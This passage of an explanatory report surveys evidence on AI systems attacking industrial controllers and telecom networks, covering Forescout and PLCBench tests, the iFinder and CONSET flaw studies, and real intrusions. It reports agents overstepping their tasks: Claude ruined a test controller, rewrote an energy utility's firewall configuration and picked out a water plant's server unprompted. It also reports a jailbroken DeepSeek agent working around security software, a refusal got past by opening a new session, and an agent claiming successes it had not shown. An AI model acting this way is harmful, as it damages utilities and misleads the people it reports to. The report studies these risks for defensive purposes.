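Forescout has also tested many models on programs much simpler than a controller's software. Between February and April 2025, it gave them four tasks. Two were to find a flaw in a short piece of code, and two were to write a working exploit for a small practice program. The models included commercial and open-source ones, as well as underground models that criminals advertise to each other. Forescout repeated the tasks with eight newer models and published the results in April 2026.

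| Task | Failed in 2025 | Failed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Find a flaw (easier) | 48% | None of 8 |
| Find a flaw (harder) | 55% | None of 8 |
| Write an exploit (easier) | 66% | 4 of 8 |
| Write an exploit (harder) | 93% | 6 of 8 |

Forescout describes the 2025 study as a test of 50 models, but it could not run 12 of the underground ones, and the percentages match a total of 44 models. Models that failed the easier exploit task did not attempt the harder one and are counted as failing both.

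Part of the improvement comes from the choice of models. The 2025 group included 16 open-source models, many of them small, and none wrote a working exploit. For 2026, Forescout picked successors to 2025's best performers and a few others that had scored well elsewhere. The fall from 93 percent to 75 percent on the hardest task therefore doesn't establish a trend.

The models' reduced need for human help is better evidence of progress. In 2025, three commercial models solved the harder exploit task, but a researcher had to run the commands and correct their mistakes. In 2026, Opus 4.6 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.5 solved it on their own from a simple prompt. Gemini 3 Pro failed the task, although the older Gemini 2.5 Pro had solved it with help. Forescout saw small errors distract the newer model from its plan. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex failed both exploit tasks because it refused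 them.

Forescout then gave the same eight models a real open-source program used in routers and Wi-Fi access points, and asked them to find a serious flaw. Only three models succeeded in any of their five runs. Opus 4.6 succeeded in three, and in one of those it found a flaw that Forescout's own analysts had missed. Every model raised a false alarm in at least one run, and four of them, including Kimi K2.5, did so in all five.

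A false alarm about a website program wastes an attacker's time, but one about a controller can be worse because checking it may mean trying an exploit on the only device available.

### A controller destroyed by accident

After adapting the exploit, Forescout's researchers asked Claude to extend it into a program to control the device remotely. Claude tried increasingly complex versions on the live controller while exploring the controller's memory layout. One version wrote to the device's permanent storage and disabled the device for good.

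OECD's *AI-Assisted Exploit Development Destroys Industrial Hardware in PLC Security Test* (2026), an automatically generated entry in a database of AI incidents, records the case. The test destroyed only one controller, but in a working plant, staff would have had to find and set up a replacement before they regained control of that part of the process.

Claude was doing what the researchers had asked when it ruined the controller. Forescout thinks the more immediate danger is an authorized agent making a mistake on a physical system, rather than an agent deciding on its own to attack one. A water company that lets an agent check its controllers for flaws could lose some of them this way. Testing on spare equipment would avoid that.

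The consequences for an attacker depend on their aim. A spy who breaks a controller loses access to it and probably alerts the staff. An attacker who wants an outage may not care how it happens. An unskilled attacker using an AI agent could cause far more damage than intended.

Fragile hardware also makes some test scores misleading. These scores count a model as successful if any one of several attempts works, but a failed attempt can break a real device and prevent further attempts. Forescout's accident doesn't show how often agents ruin equipment, and few tests record damage.

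### Harm without a software flaw

*PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng et al., 2026) tested how much harm agents can do through a controller's normal functions. It connected four commercial controllers to simulated processes, such as filling a tank or heating a liquid. The agent could reach one controller over the network and received a description of the process and a harmful goal, such as overheating the liquid. It had to work out how to communicate with the controller and which values to change, within 100 actions and one hour. A run succeeded if the process stayed in the harmful state for 30 seconds.

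Agents succeeded in 75 of 240 runs. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 38 of its 48 runs, including at least one with every combination of controller and process. The next best model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, succeeded in 15 of 48, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 8.

In 98 runs, the agent never read any valid data from the controller. Nearly all of these runs involved two of the four controllers, and three of the five models never read valid data from either one. In another 62 runs, the agent changed a value that affected the process but couldn't keep the process in the harmful state, because the controller kept correcting the value or a built-in protection activated. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 38 of the 40 runs in which it changed such a value.

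These results are better evidence of process knowledge than a written plan would be, because the agents had to overcome a control system that counteracted their changes. But the agents could watch the process and learn by trial and error, which is easier than predicting what a change will do. When Zhou and colleagues showed agents more detailed readings, the success rate after a relevant change rose from 44 to 64 percent. In a real plant, operators might notice the failed attempts.

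The processes were simplified, and the researchers wrote the harmful goals. They also limited how fast agents could send requests and barred them from actions such as reprogramming the controller. These rules protected the equipment, so the test can't show how often an unrestricted agent would break something.

An attacker who only wants disruption may not need an exploit. Forescout argues that exploits still matter because they can give deeper control of a device, including its safety functions. Its team had earlier shown how an attacker could override the safety system of a movable bridge, but that work took considerable expertise. If AI makes such work easier, attackers may do it more often. American agencies warned in August that attackers are already using AI to write scripts that target exposed Siemens controllers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven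 Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026).

### Few public zero-days in controllers

Most public results on AI and zero-days concern operating systems and browsers. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and browser when a user told it to. quantum.security's *OT Security in the Age of AI Exploits* summarizes an essay arguing that the announcement and the industry's response focused almost entirely on IT and neglected industrial systems.

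Those results still matter to plants because many operator screens and engineers' workstations run on ordinary operating systems, and a zero-day in one of these systems could help an intruder get close to the controllers. Manufacturers also build shared components into their products. A single flaw in a shared component, such as the one in Forescout's experiment, can expose several products, although an attacker may have to adapt the exploit to each one. None of this shows how well a model would find new flaws in a controller's closed firmware.

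EPICS, the control software for particle accelerators and other physics facilities, is a partial exception. The IT Nerd (2026) reported in *AI uncovers decades-old vulnerabilities in EPICS software* that in October 2026 an AI system called Cipher took under four hours to find four flaws in EPICS that were between 14.5 and 31.5 years old. The result shows that AI can find flaws in control software that people have missed for decades. But EPICS has public source code, like some of the mobile-core software in which AI systems have found flaws, and it can run on ordinary computers, so Cipher didn't face the obstacles that slowed Claude down.

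The shortage of published zero-days in controllers is only weak evidence that models can't find them. Researchers usually keep a flaw private until a fix is ready, and Anthropic could discuss only about 1 percent of the flaws Mythos Preview had found by April. Industrial fixes are slow, so a model could find many flaws in controllers long before the public heard of them.

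## What have AI systems found in telecom networks?

Telecom researchers have mostly used AI to look for flaws in the software that runs mobile cores, the phones that connect to them, and the standards that both follow. This work has uncovered dozens of new flaws, including one shared by two commercial 5G cores. Researchers have rarely used AI to attack a network from start to finish, so their work provides much less evidence on whether an AI agent could break into an operator's network.

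### Eighty-four flaws in mobile-core software

The main example is iFinder, a system of several AI agents built at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. *Understanding Implicit Trust Errors in Core Carrier Networks through Multi-Agent Flaw Discovery* (Lin, Wang et al., 2026) reports that iFinder found 84 previously unknown flaws in seven 4G and 5G cores. The cores' developers confirmed 83 of the flaws, and 81 received CVE numbers, the identifiers used in the public catalog of known vulnerabilities. All the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5.

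All seven cores are open source, so anyone can read and run their code. They come from five projects (Open5GS, free5GC, OpenAirInterface, SD-Core and eUPF), because Open5GS and OpenAirInterface each have a 4G and a 5G version. Lin and colleagues list telecom operators, companies with private 5G networks and research laboratories among those affected, but don't name any national operator that relies on this software.

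The researchers started from 22 security problems already reported in Open5GS and free5GC and found a common cause. One part of the core would act on a message without checking it because it came from another part of the core. In 12 cases, the receiving component didn't check that the message was complete and properly formed. In eight, it didn't check that the contents made sense, and in two, it didn't check that it had the resources to carry out the request. Designers of older phone networks trusted internal messages in much the same way.

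Of the two protocols involved, the newer one had more flaws, 47 compared with 37. Lin and colleagues suggest that developers check the newer protocol's messages less carefully because they see it as purely internal. Some of the 5G flaws also seem to have been carried over from 4G software.

### How iFinder checks its own findings

iFinder turned the 22 known problems into six general patterns, which a human expert reviewed. One agent searches a core's code for places that fit a pattern. Many of its reports are wrong because the check that seems to be missing is somewhere else in the program. A second agent therefore uses the official standards to work out what should have happened earlier in the exchange, and looks for the check there. A third agent tries to trigger the flaw on a running copy of the core, and revises its attempt up to five times if it fails.

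Lin and colleagues measured how much each stage helped, using old versions of Open5GS and free5GC that still contained the known flaws. With only the first agent, 37 percent of reports were correct. Adding the second agent raised this to 65 percent, and adding the third raised it to 75 percent. Neither of these two agents discarded a genuine finding.

In each of those false alarms, the agent had still crashed the core, but by hitting a different flaw from the one it described. The researchers noticed only when they compared where the program had failed. The wrong description would mislead a developer trying to write a fix, but it would hardly matter to an attacker who only wanted a crash.

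iFinder found 15 of the 22 known flaws, or 68 percent. That figure probably flatters it, because its patterns came from the same 22 flaws. Even so, four of the seven it missed involved details that the patterns didn't capture. Claude may also have seen some of the public reports in training. iFinder may well miss a larger share of flaws that nobody has reported, so a core that it has scanned is likely to contain more.

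Developers confirmed 83 of the 84 new flaws, which is a different measure from the 75 percent. It shows that the published findings are real, but Lin and colleagues don't report how many candidates iFinder produced to find those 84.

An average scan of one core took about 12 minutes and 9.8 million tokens. At the price Forescout quoted for output from Claude Opus 4.6, a similar model, this would cost at most about $245, and probably much less, because providers charge less for text a model reads than for text it writes. Cost is therefore unlikely to deter anyone from searching this kind of software.

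### Did AI do better than earlier tools?

Lin and colleagues compared iFinder with a simpler setup in which the same model, Claude, searched the code using the six patterns but none of the other stages. Claude found 8 of the 22 known flaws, and 72 percent of its reports were wrong. Without the patterns, it produced nothing usable. As in the industrial tests, much of the performance came from the harness and from knowledge that people had helped prepare.

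The researchers did not compare iFinder with a fuzzer, the usual automated tool for this work, which sends a program a huge number of odd inputs and watches for crashes. American university researchers used a fuzzer to find 119 flaws across seven 4G and three 5G implementations, according to The Hacker News' *RANsacked* (2025). Finding many flaws therefore doesn't require a language model. The totals can't show which method is better, though, because the university team concentrated on messages that reach the core from phones and base stations, whereas iFinder examined messages inside the core.

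AI may have a clearer advantage with flaws that don't cause a crash. The most serious flaw iFinder found lets an attacker redirect a subscriber's traffic while the core keeps running, and a fuzzer that looks only for crashes would probably miss it. iFinder also found 40 of its 84 flaws in Open5GS, even though the earlier fuzzing study had covered that software. Open5GS's developers have confirmed and fixed 39 of them.

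### From open-source code to commercial products

The researchers then tried attacks developed on the open-source cores against two commercial 5G cores. Both had the flaw that redirects a subscriber's outgoing traffic to the attacker. Apps and websites encrypt much of that traffic, but the attacker could still cut off the victim's connection or see which services the victim was using. One of the commercial cores also had two flaws that could interrupt service.

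The researchers used isolated test systems and equipment that the vendors had authorized, and no real subscribers were involved. Fierce Network's *AI agents expose 5G core security risks for telecom operators* describes the two products as commercial "deployments," which could wrongly suggest that the researchers attacked working networks.

Only three of the flaws appeared in either commercial product. Commercial vendors may check internal messages more carefully than open-source developers do, but the paper doesn't make clear how many of the 84 flaws the researchers tried on those products. The shared flaw is still worrying because it suggests that separate companies can make the same mistake when they build from the same standards. An attacker could then find the mistake in an open-source program and use it against a product whose code is secret.

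Lin and colleagues told the affected developers and vendors about the flaws before submitting their paper. By the time of publication, the open-source projects had fixed 58 of the 83 confirmed flaws, but three of the seven cores had received no fixes. One commercial vendor had fixed its product, and the other was still working on a fix.

To limit misuse, the researchers did not name the commercial vendors and withheld working attacks on the new flaws. They are making iFinder public, though they acknowledge that criminals could use it to look for similar flaws. One of the open-source projects has asked to keep using it for regular scans. Whether the release helps defenders more than attackers will depend largely on how fast defenders can install fixes, and telecom operators are often slow to do so.

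### Seven flaws in 5G phones

Phones are governed by the same standards as the network core they connect to. *Semantics Over Syntax* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether phones cope with messages that look normal but break the standards' rules. Its system, CONSET, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to turn passages from the standards into rules that software can check. CONSET then sent phones messages that each broke one rule and recorded which phones failed.

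The researchers tested eight phones on an isolated laboratory network. The phones' modems, which handle the cellular connection, came from four chipset families. The researchers found seven new flaws, all in MediaTek and Qualcomm modems. The often-quoted figure of 542 affected phone models is a count of models that contain any of the 64 affected chipsets, and the researchers did not test most of those models.

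MediaTek's three flaws were rated high severity, and the company released fixes. When the researchers submitted their paper, Qualcomm had confirmed one of its four flaws and paid a reward for another, and the other two were still under review. *AI spots hidden security flaws in hundreds of 5G smartphone models* (Page, 2026) reports that the team received a total of $16,000 in rewards and later found more modem flaws in Apple and Google devices.

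An attacker could use the flaws to crash a phone's modem or cut its connection, often until the owner restarted the phone. Hongxin Hu, who led the research, warns that this could block emergency calls. But the attacker would need a fake cell tower near the victims, so the damage would be local. Huang and colleagues claim only a loss of service, and did not show that anyone could steal data from a phone or use a phone to break into the operator's network.

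Ordinary software extracted the simpler rules, such as the permitted range for a setting, and GPT-4o looked for rules that connect two settings. It examined about 11,000 pairs in 1.4 hours and proposed 217 rules. It had to quote the text that supported each rule, and other software rejected any that didn't fit the official definitions. Rules connecting two settings led to the discovery of six of the seven phone flaws.

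In open-source phone software, by contrast, the simpler rules exposed most of the failures. Huang and colleagues first reported 29 distinct places where the software crashed, and the conference version of *Semantics Over Syntax* reports 46. AI mattered less there, perhaps because the software had more basic mistakes left to find.

The rules also saved a lot of time. On a sample of 6,000 pairs of settings, CONSET needed 1,458 tests and less than a day, while a more exhaustive search needed 30,600 tests and 16 days. That search would have taken more than three years to cover every pair in a single message. Speed is especially important with real phones, because a tester may have to restart the phone after each crash.

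### Can models find weaknesses in the standards?

iFinder and CONSET looked for products that handle messages badly. A standard can also be insecure itself, in which case a product may be vulnerable even if its developers follow every instruction. Mobile standards are hard for models to analyze because the documents run to thousands of pages and constantly refer to one another. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) add that a model must interpret the wording of requirements precisely and back up its conclusions with the text.

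In 2025, other researchers tested 31 models on 200 security weaknesses that engineers had already corrected in the standards. In the hardest task, a model was given the original text and had to explain what was wrong with it. OpenAI's o3-mini did best, identifying about 128 with five tries at each weakness and 89 with one. GPT-4o, which CONSET used, identified only 29 with five tries. It still worked well in CONSET, probably because turning a stated requirement into a rule is easier than noticing that a requirement is missing.

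Newer models generally did better, but DeepSeek-R1, released in the same month as o3-mini, found only 19 weaknesses in five tries. Training a small open-weight model on past revisions to the standards raised its score from 18 to 58. An organization could therefore improve a model for this work without access to the best commercial systems.

These scores don't show how useful the models would be in practice. Every passage contained a known weakness, so the test couldn't measure how often a model would flag sound text by mistake. The researchers also picked out the relevant passages, while someone looking for new weaknesses would have to search the whole standard. GPT-4o graded each answer by comparing it with the engineers' stated reason for the change, although a study with human reviewers largely supported its judgments.

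The specialized model also identified the weaknesses behind all 30 known attacks in the test, with ten tries at each. An earlier method based on formal logic had found 19. But the researchers again supplied the relevant text, and concluded that people still need to check a model's proposals.

Such checks can remove many false leads. *5GPT*, an earlier study that used GPT-4, produced 47 possible vulnerabilities in the procedures that 5G networks use to keep track of phones. Simulations of 14 of them showed that nine were real, including five new ones. The other 33 were not simulated and remain unconfirmed, though some might be real.

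### Code, devices and standards compared

| | iFinder | CONSET | 2025 test on standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examined | Mobile-core software | 5G phones | Text of the standards |
| AI model | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-4o | 31 models, with o3-mini the best |
| AI's role | Search code, review findings and demonstrate flaws | Turn written requirements into rules | Explain what is wrong with a passage |
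| Main result | 84 new flaws in seven open-source cores | 7 new flaws in commercial phones | About 128 of 200 known weaknesses in five tries |
| Check on results | Attacks on running software, then developers' confirmation | Failures on real phones, then vendors' review | Comparison with engineers' explanations |
| Harm shown | Crashed components and redirected traffic | Nearby phones losing service | None tested |

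A flaw in a standard could affect the most networks, because many vendors build from the same text, and fixing it may require changes to all their products. But the evidence that AI can find new flaws in standards is the weakest of the three, because the 2025 test used flaws that people had already found. The evidence for code is stronger, because iFinder's agents had to make their attacks work and the developers then confirmed nearly all the flaws.

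The models were also old by late 2026, so newer ones would probably find more flaws with the same help. But a model that finds more flaws can't necessarily carry out an intrusion. GPT-4o never controlled an attack in CONSET, and iFinder's agents attacked only software that the researchers had set up for them.

### Why a flaw in the core is not yet a way in

To use a flaw that iFinder found, an attacker would first have to get a message to the vulnerable component, which Lin and colleagues assume is possible. An operator that runs its core on cloud servers might expose an internal component to the internet by mistake. The researchers also confirmed that an ordinary subscriber's phone could reach internal components in five of the seven open-source cores. But an operator with strict controls at the edge of its core could block such messages, so the same software may be much safer in one network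 than another.

The operator would also have to be running an unpatched version of an affected product. Crashing a component could interrupt service for many people, but it wouldn't by itself give the attacker subscriber records or control of a server. Some programming errors that cause crashes can also let an attacker run code, but Lin and colleagues did not demonstrate this.

Redirecting a subscriber's traffic is closer to what a spy would want, but the attacker would still have to find the right person among perhaps millions of subscribers without the operator noticing. The laboratory tests didn't include either problem.

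These obstacles would matter less to intruders who were already inside the network, as Salt Typhoon was, because they might already be able to send messages to internal components. AI-discovered flaws in the core may therefore be more useful for extending an intrusion than for starting one.

Seventy of the 84 flaws iFinder found were in the gateways that set up and carry subscribers' data connections, and Fierce Network advises operators to check those gateways first. It also recommends that internal components verify who is sending them messages. That would help against flaws nobody has found yet, which software updates don't fix.

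### No public test of a whole operator network

No public cyber range seems to let an AI agent attack a complete telecom operator. None of AISI's published ranges simulates one. iFinder's test system runs real core software, but an agent doesn't have to get in through an employee's computer, find the core and work out what to do there.

The telecom industry's own benchmarks, run by GSMA, measure how well models do work such as diagnosing network faults and writing configurations, rather than how well they hack. A model that AT&T had specially trained did best at troubleshooting, but every model scored poorly at turning an operator's instructions into a working configuration. An intruder who wanted to change a network without breaking it might have the same difficulty, though one who only wanted to copy subscriber records wouldn't need that skill.

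Building a basic range looks feasible, since open-source cores run on ordinary servers and researchers already use simulated phones. A realistic range would be harder to build because it would need an office network, the systems staff use to manage equipment, and a mix of old and new technology. It would also need connections to other operators, because real intruders have used such links. Commercial vendors might have to contribute their software, and they may not want the results published.

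Such a range would be most informative if it scored each stage separately. The scores would show whether an agent got stuck in the office network, as in early attempts at AISI's industrial range, or reached the core but didn't understand it. For now, the closest thing to a test of a whole network is a real intrusion, such as the two-week attack on a European telecom company by an AI agent with its safeguards bypassed (Mascellino, 2026, *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom*).

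## What have real attacks that used AI shown?

Since 2025, attackers have used AI agents to do much of the technical work in intrusions at water, energy and telecom companies. The agents moved through office networks and stole data, but no public report confirms that they have physically disrupted a plant or utility. The best-documented attempt to reach industrial equipment, at a Mexican water utility, failed at a login page.

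Most of these accounts come from security companies that found the attackers' own files. These files can show which commands an agent ran and what it reported back. They are weaker evidence of what the attacker intended, how much time AI saved, or whether the agent's reports were true, and the companies often infer these.

### The water utility in Monterrey

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to help break into several Mexican government bodies. The security company Gambit Security recovered a large amount of material from the campaign. It published its first findings on February 24 and a technical report on April 10, according to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*. One victim was the water and drainage utility for the Monterrey metropolitan area, and Gambit asked Dragos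 to help analyze that intrusion.

Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, published in May 2026, draws on more than 350 recovered files, most of them malicious scripts that AI had written. Claude planned the intrusion and wrote and used the attack tools. GPT models analyzed the data that came back and wrote it up in Spanish.

The attacker got into the utility's office network in January and told Claude to gather information about it. Claude found a server running software that links the plant's control systems to the office network so staff can monitor and control equipment through a web page. Claude recognized the server as a possible route to the plant's operations and rated it a valuable target, though nobody had told Claude to look for industrial systems. It read the manufacturer's documentation and made many automated attempts to log in, all of which failed. Dragos found no sign that the attacker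 had reached the control systems.

None of the techniques was new. Claude's main tool was a 17,000-line program whose 49 modules all built on publicly available methods. Dragos was more impressed by how quickly Claude developed its tools. When a tool failed, Claude revised it and tried again. One program for controlling compromised machines went from a basic version to what Dragos considers professional quality within two days. Dragos estimates that AI cut tool-building from days or weeks to hours.

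### How much did Claude know about the plant?

The files are good evidence that Claude did most of the technical work and picked out the industrial server on its own initiative. Dragos goes further and concludes that Claude supplied knowledge of industrial systems that the attacker lacked. It infers this because the attacker's recorded behavior shows no such knowledge. That is reasonable, but an attacker who knew something about water plants and saw no need to mention it could have left the same files.

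Claude also showed fairly modest knowledge, since recognizing an industrial product and reading its manual doesn't require understanding how a water plant works. Claude never got far enough to need that understanding, so the case adds little to the evidence on whether models can predict the physical effects of an attack. It does show that a model's suggestion can lead an intruder with no apparent interest in industrial equipment to attack it. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026), a notice from the water sector's security information-sharing group, also emphasizes that nobody had explicitly given Claude this task.

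Dragos says a person would take considerably longer to find and rank such a server than the few hours Claude needed, but it doesn't compare Claude with a timed human expert. Dragos also found that the attacker didn't reach the control systems, though its account describes an examination of the attacker's files, not of the plant's own equipment. Still, those hundreds of files held the attacker's tools and results, so a successful break-in would probably have left some trace in them.

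Accounts of the wider campaign conflict. Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* counts 11 government organizations besides the utility, while Live Science counts nine agencies and attributes the attack to a small group. Mexico's tax authority, its electoral institute and the state of Jalisco denied that the attacker had breached them, according to Rankiteo's *Monterrey Water Utility and Civil Registry of Mexico*. Jalisco officials acknowledged an intrusion but said it affected only federal systems.

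Dragos, which sells network monitoring, concludes from the case that firewalls, passwords and software updates are no longer enough without monitoring. Monitoring might well have exposed the intruder sooner. But as far as anyone can tell, Claude was stopped by a login page it couldn't get past, so the case is at least as good an argument for strong passwords. Dragos also says, against its own commercial interest, that some public discussion has exaggerated the danger, and that the AI models of the time gave attackers no new abilities specific to industrial systems.

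### Two weeks inside a European telecom provider

On November 8, 2026, the security company Malbear Labs described an AI agent that had spent more than two weeks attacking a European telecom provider and 13 organizations that used its data center and cloud services. The agent ran on DeepSeek Flash, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and the attacker had bypassed the model's safeguards. Malbear found no refusals in the agent's records.

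Malbear discovered the attack by chance during a routine search for folders left open on the internet. One was the attacker's working folder, which held more than 70 session transcripts and the agent's own reports.

The transcripts show that the human operator did little during the attack. Mascellino reports that the operator chose which part of the network to attack, put three internal machines off limits and asked about weaknesses the agent had listed. Other messages were as short as "Go on" or "Stop." The agent broke in through a flaw that the manufacturer fixed in August, gained a second foothold, and collected passwords and keys. It changed its approach without asking when security software blocked one of its attacks, and it wrote a replacement when the software blocked one of its tools.

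Someone had also built or adapted the agent's harness, written its long instructions and picked the victim beforehand. The operator checked in only from time to time during the two weeks, and the agent may have sat idle between one "Go on" and the next, so the duration isn't comparable with the 15 hours that GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed on AISI's Zero Energy range.

The transcripts show the agent extracting dozens of sets of login credentials, private keys and a healthcare organization's directory of user accounts. In its reports, the agent also claimed to have reached subscriber billing records, a database that Malbear describes as holding millions of patient records, and about 80 backups from a system that monitors the provider's customers. Malbear's post doesn't establish whether any victim confirmed these claims, how much data left the network, or whether the agent breached all 13 organizations.

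An agent's claims of success need checking, as the imitated devices in *ReproBench* showed. News coverage can leave out this uncertainty. Estadão's *IA autônoma invadiu operadora de telecomunicações na Europa por 2 semanas* reports that the research points to compromised health records, without distinguishing what the agent did from what it claimed to have done.

Although the victim was in the telecom business, the attack provides only limited evidence about telecom technology. Billing records would be useful to a spy, but Mascellino doesn't describe any access to a mobile core, intercepted calls or loss of service. The agent mostly attacked servers and databases of the kind any large company might run, so the attack doesn't show whether an agent could navigate the specialized software in which iFinder found flaws.

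Malbear considers the activity consistent with an operator of Chinese origin but does not link it to any government. It calls the campaign "Operation Snowball" and, like other security companies, benefits from the attention that a named campaign attracts. The larger claims would be much more convincing if the telecom provider confirmed them.

### State-linked attackers and Claude

Anthropic had reported an earlier case in which an AI agent did most of the hacking. In September 2025 it noticed suspicious activity on its service and traced it to what it describes as a state-sponsored espionage group, according to Security Today's *AI Used as Part of Sophisticated Espionage Campaign* (2025). Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the group GTG-1002. The group used Claude to carry out intrusions as well as advise on them, and people supervised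 with little direct involvement.

The targets included government and critical infrastructure organizations, according to Tessl's *Anthropic details how attackers are weaponising Claude Code*. An attack on critical infrastructure can mean stealing documents from a utility's office network without reaching its equipment, which Assante and Lee classify as Stage 1 activity. The campaign is evidence that AI can do a large part of a state's espionage work, but not that Claude operated industrial equipment or a phone network.

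Anthropic has different evidence about an attack than Dragos or Malbear does. As Claude's provider, it can examine what a user asked Claude to do, even if the user never leaves a folder open. It can't see everything that happened on the victim's network, or what the attackers did with other models. The link to a government is an inference, and outsiders would need Anthropic's evidence to check it.

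The report could both help and hurt Anthropic's business. It makes the company look vigilant and its model capable, but it also associates Claude with a serious attack. Anthropic says it publishes such cases to help others strengthen their defenses.

In 2026 Anthropic followed up with an analysis of 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity over the previous year. It counted 13,873 actions, covering 482 techniques and all 14 categories in a standard catalog of attackers' methods. Attackers evidently use Claude at every stage of an intrusion. The counts don't show how often the intrusions worked, and they leave out attackers Anthropic didn't notice.

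### Other utilities and emergency services

Unit 42, the research team at security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a 2026 campaign that affected a transportation organization, Mexican ministries and municipal water utilities in Mexico and Ecuador. It refers to Gambit's findings as an earlier account of related activity, so one of these utilities may be Monterrey's. Adding up cases from different companies' reports could count the same victim twice. Unit 42 does not report that the attackers reached any control systems.

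The evidence of AI use is also less direct than in Monterrey. During an April intrusion, the attackers tried one numbered script after another until they copied the data they wanted. Unit 42 considers this trial and error typical of work with a language model, but people work this way too. The attackers' server also hosted a chat interface for language models, which is a stronger clue. Unit 42 writes that the attackers left their prompt history exposed, but it quotes none of the prompts, which would have been better evidence than the scripts' file names.

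In a case in Australia, an AI agent caused trouble by accident. In late June 2026, a suspected ransomware operator used Claude Sonnet 4.6 in intrusions at six organizations, including an energy utility, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing*, which summarizes another Gambit investigation. Claude tried to change the utility's firewall settings, ran into errors, and uploaded an edited version of the whole configuration. The firewall then became unreachable.

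Help Net Security mentions no effect on the energy supply. The firewall case, like the controller Claude ruined in Forescout's laboratory, suggests that an agent can do damage its operator never asked for.

Claude also refused to continue in one of these intrusions after it recognized a live system whose owner had apparently not authorized the work. The refusal delayed the operator, who then persuaded Claude to go on in a new session.

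In November 2026 the security company Acronis reported that a single operator had used a system of 12 AI agents against organizations in 11 countries. Acronis' *BOSSAI* lists Taiwan's emergency services among the targets. An outage there could lead to deaths, but the listing does not mean that one occurred.

### No confirmed physical disruption

None of these attacks is known to have stopped a pump, opened a breaker or interrupted a phone network. Dragos, a company that investigates many industrial incidents, wrote in May 2026 that it had not seen attackers use autonomous AI to compromise and disrupt infrastructure. Its statement predates the strongest models of late 2026.

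The laboratory results are more alarming than the record of real attacks. In the laboratory, Booz Allen's agents moved physical equipment within minutes, while the only known attempt by an agent to enter a working water utility's control systems failed. Real plants may be harder to attack than laboratories. Another possible reason is that most of the attackers in these cases wanted data or money and had little reason to tamper with physical equipment. Attackers may also have lacked access to the best models. There are too few public cases to tell these explanations apart.

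A lack of reports is better evidence that no disruption happened than that no spying did, because people notice when the water or power goes off. But they may not learn the cause. Staff at a Polish heating plant, for example, first blamed a contractor for what was actually an attack. Even an investigator who finds the harmful command may not be able to tell whether a person or an AI agent sent it, because the controller receives the same message either way.

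AI could also have contributed to a disruption without acting as an agent. If a person used an AI-written script, like those aimed at Siemens controllers, to shut down a machine, the incident might never be recorded as an AI attack.

### Why careless attackers dominate the record

A striking number of these cases came to light because the attacker made a basic mistake. Besides the telecom attack, at least three others in 2026 fit this pattern:

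- The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) describes an operation that used Claude Code to help exploit more than 900 targets. Researchers found it through an exposed server.
- CybersecAsia's *Autonomous AI agent scans 460 targets, exposes hacking infrastructure after error* (2026) covers a DeepSeek agent that breached at least three organizations. The agent itself accidentally exposed the files that gave the operation away.
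- ThreatRoundup's *A Jailbroken AI Agent Did the Hacking for an Attacker Who Couldn’t* (2026) reports on a French-speaking attacker who stole an insurer's customer database and the archives of 13 town halls. The attacker had left a server's home directory open to the internet.

Unit 42 calls such mistakes by less skilled attackers the most reliable way to track them. This creates a selection effect, in which the cases researchers see differ systematically from the ones they miss. Suppose there are 100 careful attackers and 100 careless ones, and researchers discover 20 percent of the careless ones but only 1 percent of the careful ones. They would find 20 careless attackers and one careful one. Careful attackers would then be half of all attackers but less than 5 percent of the published cases. The real detection rates are unknown, but any large difference between them would have a similar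 effect.

Monitoring creates a second selection effect. Anthropic can spot misuse of Claude on its own service, but nobody can monitor a model that an attacker runs on private computers in the same way. Claude's frequent appearance in incident reports may partly reflect Anthropic's monitoring and its willingness to publish what it finds, so it is poor evidence that attackers prefer Claude.

Both effects probably hide the most capable attackers. In *Dark models* (2026), Kang Lee, who studies technology and geopolitics at the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that AI is making Chinese cyberattacks harder to detect and punish. If Lee is right, the state-backed groups with the most patience for industrial targets are among the least likely to appear in the public record.

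Security companies and journalists also prefer dramatic stories, so they rarely report attacks in which an AI agent quickly gave up. The published cases may therefore exaggerate how much a typical criminal achieves with AI, even as they understate what the best attackers can do.

### What the operators still had to do

The exposed records show how attackers and agents divide the work, which most tests don't. The French-speaking attacker typed 1,801 instructions in nine days and sometimes couldn't find the output files. The agent wrote the scanners, the exploits and the scripts for stealing data. This is the clearest sign of uplift among these cases, since someone with so little skill probably couldn't have done the work alone.

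The telecom attacker seems to have given far fewer instructions. The difference may come from the harness, the model or the people. An operator who prepares thorough instructions and chooses a promising target may only need to send "Go on" afterwards. Two attacks with the same number of human messages could therefore depend on very different amounts of human skill, so a count of messages is only a rough measure of an agent's autonomy.

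Attackers can also choose among many victims, whereas a cyber range gives the agent only one network. The DeepSeek agent in CybersecAsia's report scanned more than 460 targets and is known to have breached three, or roughly 0.7 percent. The operation in The DFIR Report scanned millions of targets to find its 900 or so. Many of those targets probably didn't run the vulnerable software, so these rates are a poor measure of the agents' skill.

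They do explain why a mediocre agent can be useful to a thief, who will take data from whichever company is easiest to break into. But an attacker who wants to shut down one particular water plant can't make up for a failure there by attacking another one.

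## How far do test results carry over to working, defended systems?

Test results seem to carry over fairly well to poorly protected office networks and much less well to defended plants. Criminals already use AI agents to break into real organizations through known weaknesses, much as agents do in tests. But no public test is known to have combined a realistic network, staff who respond to the attack and a full-scale physical process. Existing tests make attacks look too easy in some ways and too hard in others, so a forecast about a defended water plant or phone operator depends on which effect is larger.

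### Why tests may overstate the danger

AISI acknowledged in April 2026 that it couldn't say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system, because AISI's test ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

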